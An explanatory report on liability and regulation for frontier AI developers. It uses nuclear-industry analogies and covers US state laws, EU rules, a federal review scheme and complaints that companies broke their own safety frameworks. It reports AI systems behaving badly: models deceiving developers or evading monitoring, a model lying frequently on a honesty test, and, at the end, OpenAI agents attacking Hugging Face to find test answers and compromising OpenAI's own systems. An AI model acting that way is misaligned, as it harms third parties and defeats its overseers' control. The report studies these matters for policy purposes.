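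CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* reported that FirstEnergy's own investigation also found that managers had put too much emphasis on production. The NRC fined the company more than $5 million, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. In 2006, FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. As with Boeing, the regulator had failed to stop the danger, but prosecutors could bring charges for misleading it.

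### Who would pay for a nuclear accident

In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build reactors because an accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which guarantees some money to victims and limits what the industry has to pay.

Under the current rules, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of liability insurance for its site. If an accident causes more harm than that, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the total is:

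*$500 million + (95 × $166 million) ≈ $16.3 billion*

This amount is also the limit on liability. If the damage is greater, Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims, but has not promised to pay them in full. In a serious accident, operators must give up certain defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. In 2024, Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

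Critics argue that the liability cap makes operators less careful, because they don't have to pay for the worst accidents. This follows from Shavell's model. Defenders reply that without the cap there might be no private operators to hold liable, and that victims are better off with a large, certain fund than with an unlimited claim against a bankrupt utility. After Three Mile Island, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, far below the limit.

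The way the pool splits the bill is probably a bigger problem for incentives than the cap, because the company at fault pays no more per reactor than any other. Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of harm to the public. The operator's insurer pays the first $500 million, and the other $9.5 billion comes to $100 million for each reactor in the country. A company with one reactor pays $100 million whether its own plant or somebody else's caused the accident. Removing the cap wouldn't change that. The pool does give operators a strong reason to worry about one another, and so to support INPO.

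An operator still has a lot to lose from an accident. The owner of Three Mile Island lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for about three months. But insurance also covers much of the damage to a company's own plant, and an accident could do far more damage to a nearby city than the reactor is worth.

Economists have tried to value the liability cap by estimating what operators would pay for full insurance without it. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated this at about $22 million a year for each reactor. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. The estimates differ so much because they depend on the probability of very rare accidents. Even a perfect estimate would measure only the size of the subsidy, not whether it had made anyone less careful.

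A government could set up a similar pool for AI developers without the flat charges. It could, for instance, make the developer that caused a disaster pay first, up to most of what it owns, before asking the others to contribute.

### Karen Silkwood's plutonium

Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at Kerr-McGee's plutonium fuel plant in Oklahoma. In November 1974, tests found plutonium on her body and in her apartment. She died in a car crash that month, on her way to meet a reporter. Her father sued Kerr-McGee over the contamination, and a jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

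Kerr-McGee argued that it had substantially complied with federal safety rules, and that a state jury therefore had no authority to punish it. This argument was stronger than it would be in most industries, because the US Supreme Court had confirmed in 1983 that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, and a $10 million penalty for unsafe conduct closely resembles regulation.

In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court nevertheless ruled 5–4 that federal law did not bar the punitive damages. The majority relied mainly on the Price-Anderson Act, reasoning that Congress would hardly have insured operators against state-law suits if it had thought federal regulation already ruled them out. The Court admitted some tension in forbidding a state to write safety rules while letting its juries punish unsafe companies, but thought Congress had chosen to tolerate it. The dissenters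 had no objection to compensation but thought punitive damages interfered with the NRC's job. The case went back to the lower courts, and in 1986 Kerr-McGee settled for $1.38 million without admitting liability.

Congress changed the Price-Anderson Act in 1988, and several federal appeals courts have since held, including in the lawsuits over Three Mile Island, that a nuclear operator meets its duty of care if it keeps radiation within the federal limits. A neighbour who received a dose below the limit can't win by persuading a jury that the limit was too high. *Silkwood* is often cited to show that compliance doesn't protect operators from liability, but this is no longer quite right.

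The courts made compliance with the federal dose limit an almost complete defence, though Congress had not expressly done so. Their reasoning was plausible, because a jury that chose its own safe dose would in effect be setting a new standard for the plant. If an AI regulator set a precise limit, such as a maximum rate at which a model may comply with dangerous requests, courts could treat compliance with it the same way.

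### Fukushima and the captured regulator

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and cut off the power needed to cool its reactors. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 the commission called the Fukushima accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. By 2006, both TEPCO and the main regulator had known that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cut off all its power. TEPCO did not protect the plant, and the regulator did not require it to. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

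The commission described one episode that plainly shows regulatory capture. Regulators told operators that they needn't plan for a long loss of all power because it was so unlikely, then asked the operators to write the justification for this decision. An operator that later pointed to the official standard would have been citing the industry's own reasoning.

Some companies did more than the regulator required. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a tsunami of similar height, but it survived because its owner had built it on higher ground.

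Holding individuals responsible was very difficult. Prosecutors declined to charge TEPCO's executives, but a citizens' panel forced three of them to stand trial for professional negligence resulting in death. The evidence showed that company staff had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, and that an executive had postponed protective work while experts studied the question further. A court acquitted all three in 2019 because it didn't think they could have been expected to foresee such a tsunami and shut the plant. It noted that nobody, including the regulators, had told TEPCO to stop operating until it had built better defences. Japan's Supreme Court upheld two of the acquittals in March 2025. The third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the year before.

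Shareholders had more success at first. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen, then worth almost $100 billion, for failing in their duty to the company. None could have paid more than a tiny fraction of that sum. In June 2025, an appeals court overturned the order, again because it didn't think the executives had enough reason to foresee the tsunami.

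These judgments don't necessarily contradict the Diet commission. A court decides whether a particular person should have acted on the information available at the time, while the commission asked why a whole system had failed. But the regulator's failures helped the executives. If the regulator had demanded a higher sea wall and TEPCO had refused, the executives would have found it much harder to argue that waiting was reasonable.

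In Japan, TEPCO was strictly liable to victims, with no cap, and still left the plant exposed. It had to arrange only 120 billion yen of cover in advance, but has since paid victims more than 10 trillion yen, largely with money from a government-backed fund that keeps it solvent. Trout calls the effect of an expected rescue on a company's caution "charity hazard." Unlimited liability does little for safety if the company can't pay and the government won't let it fail.

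### Making the operator argue that its plant is safe

Britain requires a nuclear operator to write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the plant is safe enough for a particular use, rather than relying mainly on detailed rules. The nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The regulator examines the argument and can withhold permission if it isn't convinced. The operator is supposed to identify the dangers itself, so it can't excuse a failure to consider tsunamis by saying that nobody told it to.

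The test for "safe enough" is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". This is stricter than the American negligence test of *B < PL*, because a British operator has to take a precaution unless its cost (*B*) is grossly out of proportion to the harm it would be expected to prevent (*PL*). If *d* is the point at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, the operator must act whenever:

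*B < d × PL*

Suppose a better pump costs £5 million and would prevent £2 million of expected harm. An American court would not call the operator negligent for leaving it out. If the disproportion factor *d* is 3, a British operator has to install it, because £5 million is less than three times the £2 million of expected harm. British regulators have suggested values of *d* from about 2 to 10, with higher values for graver risks.

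The weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants to reach a particular conclusion. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence.

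Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It missed the key dangers, and BAE had left unresolved about 40% of the hazards it identified. Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. He recommended shorter safety cases that the equipment's operators could understand, and suggested renaming them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of reassurance.

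### Safety cases for AI

Since 2024, researchers have tried to write safety cases for frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute has made them a research priority, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think much of this work uses the term "safety case" without following enough of the method.

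Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases cover only the decision to release a finished model, and argue that it is safe because tests haven't found it doing anything terrible. An engineer's safety argument for an aircraft engine would start with the design and continue until the engine went out of service, rather than rely only on test planes not having crashed. An AI developer could similarly explain what it removed from the training data, why it chose one training method over another, and how it will respond to problems after release.

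Feakins and colleagues sketch such a case. Its top-level claim is that the model will not lead to a catastrophe. The case then covers two ways the model might do so, by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction or by deceiving its developers about its goals. For each danger, the developer has to describe its controls during development, at release and afterwards, give evidence that they work, and explain why the evidence supports the claim. One published AI example skips this explanation and goes straight from test results to the conclusion that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

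This is good advice, but it may be hard to follow. Engineers choose an engine's parts and know roughly how each will behave, whereas AI developers have to discover what a model can do after training it, so their safety argument will always have to rely more on testing the finished product. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the numerical methods engineers use would work poorly for AI. Even the British test for acceptable risk becomes hard to apply, because if *L* is the end of humanity, almost any precaution is worth its cost.

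Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that developers should write safety cases. He worries that writing them harms people's judgement, and would prefer that developers concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. The team that wrote the Nimrod safety case was supposed to do that too, so Greenblatt's worry deserves more weight than this reply gives it.

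One possible remedy is for someone else to write a risk case, which argues that the model is dangerous, and for reviewers to read it alongside the safety case. An influential early paper on AI safety cases briefly suggested this. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the original idea was to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. Even if both points are right, an opposing argument could still help. A team assigned to prove the Nimrod unsafe might well have asked what would happen if fuel reached the hot pipe.

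The British system also depends on a regulator that can reject the operator's argument. Under Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, the company both writes the argument and decides whether to accept it.

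## What do the AI safety laws now in force require, and do they offer a defence?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. None of these laws gives developers that comply protection from lawsuits. Only California's is in force so far. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the main duties in Illinois start a year later. The European Union's rules go further and carry much larger fines, but they don't block victims' claims either. The US federal government took the most drastic action in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. It now reviews new models under a framework that it hasn't published.

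### Fining a company for breaking its own rules

The state laws resemble the scheme of "enforced self-regulation" that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under this scheme, the government would order each company to write safety rules suited to its own business. Citizens' groups could comment on the rules before a regulator approved them or sent them back as too weak. The company would employ its own inspectors, and government staff would check that they were independent and tough enough. Breaking the approved rules would be illegal.

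Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rules that fitted each company better than a general code could. They knew that companies might write rules to evade the spirit of the law, and they relied mainly on official approval to prevent this.

California's SB 53 does not require a developer's safety framework to be approved. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the dangers of using a model inside the company. A framework that skipped one of these would presumably break the law. But a company could describe a weak approach to all ten and still meet this duty,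 because the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The company can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends this approach. It argues that rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious dangers. SB 53 therefore requires companies, which have much of the expertise, to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later.

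This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but the state has few means of verifying what companies disclose. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services collect reports but doesn't authorise it to inspect a developer or order a test. Independent experts are also scarce. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

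Legislatures had earlier passed stronger bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the frontier AI bills of 2025 left out the developer liability in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have banned the release of models posing certain risks. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The final version, the RAISE Act, does not include that ban.

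CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern across the states, where modest bills that mirrored existing industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed. This may be because the companies had a lot of influence over the bills, or because legislators preferred to copy existing practice when nobody had tested anything stricter.

### What the three states require

The three laws use nearly the same definitions, including California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and call a company above both thresholds a large frontier developer. They address catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack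 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the framework and audit a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
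| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who can sue over a breach of the safety duties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| State duties that federal rules could replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |

All frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model when they release it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would break the law but not face the $1 million fine.

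New York's version is stricter in some details. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each danger. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also write rules, including extra reporting requirements. In both New York and Illinois, a large developer must file a statement of its owners and contacts and pay a share of the programme's costs before it may operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement is a little like a licence, except that meeting it does not depend on whether the model is safe.

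Incident reporting is narrower than it sounds. A critical safety incident has to involve one of the following:

- death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

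The last item doesn't require injury, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the break-in might count only if the agent had also deceived its developer. The state laws would therefore leave out many AI equivalents of the near misses that pilots report.

The public will also learn little from the reports, which all three states exempt from public-records requests. California will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

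The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.01% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion a year. Several violations could cost more, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws don't clearly cap what a company might owe for a single day. Still, bad publicity and later lawsuits probably worry the largest developers more than the fines.

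### The Illinois audit

From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit by an independent third party, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the main difference between the Illinois law and the other two. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and forbid note-taking. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions.

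The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, but doesn't have to decide whether the framework is good enough to prevent a disaster. A company that promised one superficial test for weapons risk and carried it out could receive an entirely favourable audit.

The law lets the Attorney General and the emergency management agency see the audit report on request, but the developer can first redact trade secrets and other sensitive information. The auditor could therefore know about a problem that the Attorney General can't read about without further legal action. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

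The audit should still catch some broken promises, because an auditor with access to internal records could discover that a company had skipped a test it claimed to have run. Outsiders who score published frameworks can't do that. At the signing, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared the law with the safeguards governments built for cars and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. That comparison is generous to the law, since no AI developer in Illinois will need official approval for a new model.

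### Do companies promise less when a promise becomes binding?

If the government can fine a company for breaking its own rules, the company has a reason to write vaguer or weaker ones. A developer that promises ten tests and runs nine has broken the law, even though it ran more tests than a rival that complied by promising five and running five.

The history of the frameworks gives this objection some support. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both loosened their frameworks in 2025, before any state could fine them for a breach, so the timing alone can't show that the law was responsible.

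How companies organised their documents is better evidence. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI did something similar in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. A company that does this can put ambitious promises in the voluntary document and limit its legal duties to the compliance document.

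The tactic may not work. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework broadly, as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could argue that a voluntary policy fits this definition, whatever the company calls it. The ban on misleading statements also covers what a developer tells the public, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

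Legal requirements can also lead companies to make commitments that their voluntary frameworks lack. OpenAI's second document covers harmful manipulation, which its voluntary framework leaves out. California's law doesn't list manipulation as a catastrophic risk, but the EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to assess it. This suggests that governments can prevent some of the retreat by specifying which dangers a framework must cover and letting companies decide how to deal with them.

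### What compliance proves in court

None of the three state laws provides that a developer who complied took reasonable care. California's law states that its duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Illinois's law uses the same words, as does the version of New York's law in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026). Someone injured by an AI model can therefore still sue for negligence or a defective product, and compliance remains ordinary evidence for the jury to weigh.

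Victims can't sue merely because a developer broke one of these safety laws. New York and Illinois expressly decline to create a right to sue, and in California only the Attorney General can recover the penalty. But a victim who already has a negligence claim could try to use the breach as evidence. Suppose a developer promised in its framework to filter requests about weapons, switched the filter off to save money, and someone then used the model in an attack. California's SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so breaking the promise would also violate the statute. The victim could argue that this was negligence per se. If a court agreed, the developer's own promise would become the standard of care.

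That argument applies only to the kind of harm the legislature meant to prevent. These laws are about catastrophes, so it would help far fewer people than it might seem to. The family of one person whom a chatbot encouraged to commit suicide, for example, would have to rely mainly on other law.

New York added a clause to the RAISE Act that slightly favours developers. Under it, nothing in the Act stops a large developer from arguing that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. Developers could probably have made that argument without the clause. It isn't a compliance defence, because it concerns who or what caused the harm, not whether the developer followed the rules.

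Each state also lets developers comply with some federal rules instead of its own. California and New York can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as theirs, and a developer that follows it meets the state's reporting duty. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks state law. Illinois does the same for its whole Act, but only if the federal rules also require an equivalent independent audit. None of the three accepts compliance with European law instead, though a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let developers meet a similar duty by agreeing to the EU's safety requirements.

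This substitution saves developers from filing the same report several times. It doesn't protect them from victims' claims, because the clause preserving other remedies still applies. Similar laws in three large states already give developers what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a de facto national standard, so federal recognition would mainly reduce paperwork.

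### The defences in Texas and Colorado

Texas and Colorado wrote compliance defences into their AI laws, but those laws address different problems. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, bans developing or using AI with intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating illegally. A company isn't liable under the Act if it discovers its violation through testing, through feedback from others or by following a state agency's guidelines. Discovering the violation through an internal review also qualifies if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the one published by NIST, the US standards agency.

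Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, covered AI that makes important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. To use its defence, a company had to find the violation, fix it, and comply with the NIST framework or an equivalent. The law separately gave developers that met its requirements a rebuttable presumption that they had used reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In 2025, after long arguments over rewriting the law, the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026.

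As enacted, Colorado's defence was harder to qualify for than Texas's, because it required a company both to discover the violation and to have a sound management system. A Texas company that finds a violation by testing its own system doesn't need to have followed NIST's framework. Texas also separately gives companies 60 days to fix a problem before it sues. Both states' approaches reward companies for looking for their own mistakes, which is better than rewarding them for filing the right document.

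Both defences apply only when the state's attorney general enforces the AI law. Colorado's text stated that its presumption and defence did not apply to other legal claims, and the Texas defence covers only actions under the Act's own enforcement section. An injured person suing for negligence would face neither defence. Legislators can therefore reward good management without affecting victims' rights if they limit the defence to government enforcement.

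### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, unless the Commission's AI Office grants an exemption. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

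The Code of Practice explains in more detail how to comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the Code's safety chapter, and Meta as one that declined. Signatories must assess four kinds of danger: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They normally have to bring in independent evaluators for a new model, and the Code recommends giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days with the model before release. Signatories may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves.

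Reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If the incident continues, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks. Its final report must include the root cause. Although the developer investigates itself, this is closer to an accident investigation than anything in the state laws.

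A developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but the Code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. Following a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, would count for more because it creates a presumption that the company meets the duties the standard covers. Companies that use neither must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

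The practical benefit of signing the Code is fewer questions from the regulator. Under the Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, a company that hasn't signed is expected to explain how its measures satisfy the law, for example by comparing them with the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what it does. This is a sensible use of a standard, because it lets the regulator focus on the companies it understands least while keeping the power to question the rest.

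The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission has had these powers for only about four months, so it is too early to tell how willing it is to use them against an American company.

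The AI Act doesn't compensate victims, but it leaves their existing rights to compensation intact, including those under the new Product Liability Directive. Signing the Code would be useful evidence for a developer in a lawsuit, but it wouldn't end the case.

### A federal standard that nobody can read

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of frontier AI. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not have created one alone, because a compulsory permit would need authority from a statute. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) criticised the order for not making the framework mandatory.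 If Just Security is right about the law, that criticism should be directed mostly at Congress.

The administration soon found another way to stop a release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Export rules can apply to a chatbot because giving a foreigner access to controlled technology may count as exporting it, even inside the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic" and thought it might preview how the government would regulate AI. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

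No state law has imposed a comparable loss on a developer. A company can easily absorb a $1 million fine, but it loses customers as well as revenue when its best product is unavailable for 19 days. In that sense, the federal government has held developers to account more forcefully than any state has. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the episode as further evidence that everyone involved needs a more stable system of regulation.

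The government reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique by the think tank Center for American Progress that calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to see it. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration technology adviser, had already complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

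Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the government's exact tests for hacking ability might help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish which models it reviews, what kinds of danger it looks for, who decides and how a company can appeal. The FDA, for example, protects trade secrets but publishes its rules for approving drugs.

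Without those rules, outsiders can't tell whether the government held back a model because it was dangerous or because officials disliked the company. They also can't tell whether a model it let through passed a demanding test. A developer could announce that the government had reviewed its model, and the public couldn't find out what the review covered. This makes the officials who run the system as hard to hold to account as the companies.

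An unpublished standard is of little use to victims, who can't show that a developer broke a rule they have never seen, and it should be of little use to developers in court. To block a lawsuit on the basis of a federal decision, a company would normally have to show what the government decided and why, as Merck had to with the FDA's letter about Fosamax. An informal clearance under a voluntary scheme would be weak evidence of the decision or the reasons for it, so a judge would have good reason to let the case go ahead.

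## What has happened when AI developers were accused of failing their own rules?

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules in February 2026 and again in September. Both times OpenAI replied that it had complied, and California isn't known to have penalised it over either complaint. In November, after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the state sued OpenAI under general laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance, not under SB 53.

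### The February complaint

In early February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework required safeguards against a model deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

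OpenAI answered that its framework required these safeguards only if a model combined strong hacking skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in the model, but OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and was relying on substitute measures.

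The distinction is sensible, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything, but OpenAI published its clarification in the same report that justified the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. Gallagher, who sets out the Midas Project's evidence in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler agreed with Calvin. Gallagher adds that OpenAI wrote in the report's introduction that it was activating the safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

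California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. If the state had sued, a judge could have decided what the framework meant, but nobody had the power to decide before the model went on sale. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and developers would gain less from vague wording if courts read safety frameworks the same way.

### The missing risk tiers

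The second complaint concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, its official framework under SB 53. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. On September 14, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of failing to apply the framework. The group said OpenAI had promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each danger, but had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

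When asked about its legal duties, OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It pointed out that it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, a voluntary document it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence against the accusation that it broke the law, because its newer framework is loosely worded. OpenAI wrote there that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and listed no tiers for manipulation. It promised to publish details of its assessments when a model launches, but didn't expressly promise to publish the tier.

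But OpenAI also wrote, without any such qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each danger when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Outsiders can't tell whether it did this for Astra. If it did, it could easily have published the result, and if it didn't, it probably broke its own framework.

The missing tier matters little for cyberattacks, because OpenAI defines Tier 3 in nearly the same words as Critical in the older framework. It matters more for loss of control, because the older framework has no such category, according to the Midas Project. A Tier 2 model can reliably avoid detection across a range of tests. At Tier 3, the developer can no longer rely on monitoring to show that the model isn't evading human control. OpenAI did publish related findings, including that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions, but a model can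 behave better than its predecessor and still be able to escape supervision.

### Complaints about Google and xAI

Gallagher describes similar lapses at other companies. In August 2025, xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Because xAI had set a numerical limit, this lapse was much easier to spot than OpenAI's, but SB 53 was not yet in force.

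Google's case concerns a February 2026 update to a reasoning mode called Deep Think. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said it was based on. Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities". It first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied. Later it said that it had done additional evaluations and that these had confirmed the update was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model.

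These accounts come from the accuser, and the companies might dispute parts of them. But Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described the same temptation. Gallagher quotes him as writing that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, though Karnofsky didn't think the company had given in to it. If he is right about the pressure, a company is more likely to break its rules by misjudging a model than by openly ignoring a threshold, and a regulator would need access to the underlying tests to notice the misjudgment.

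### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

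Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its own research systems.

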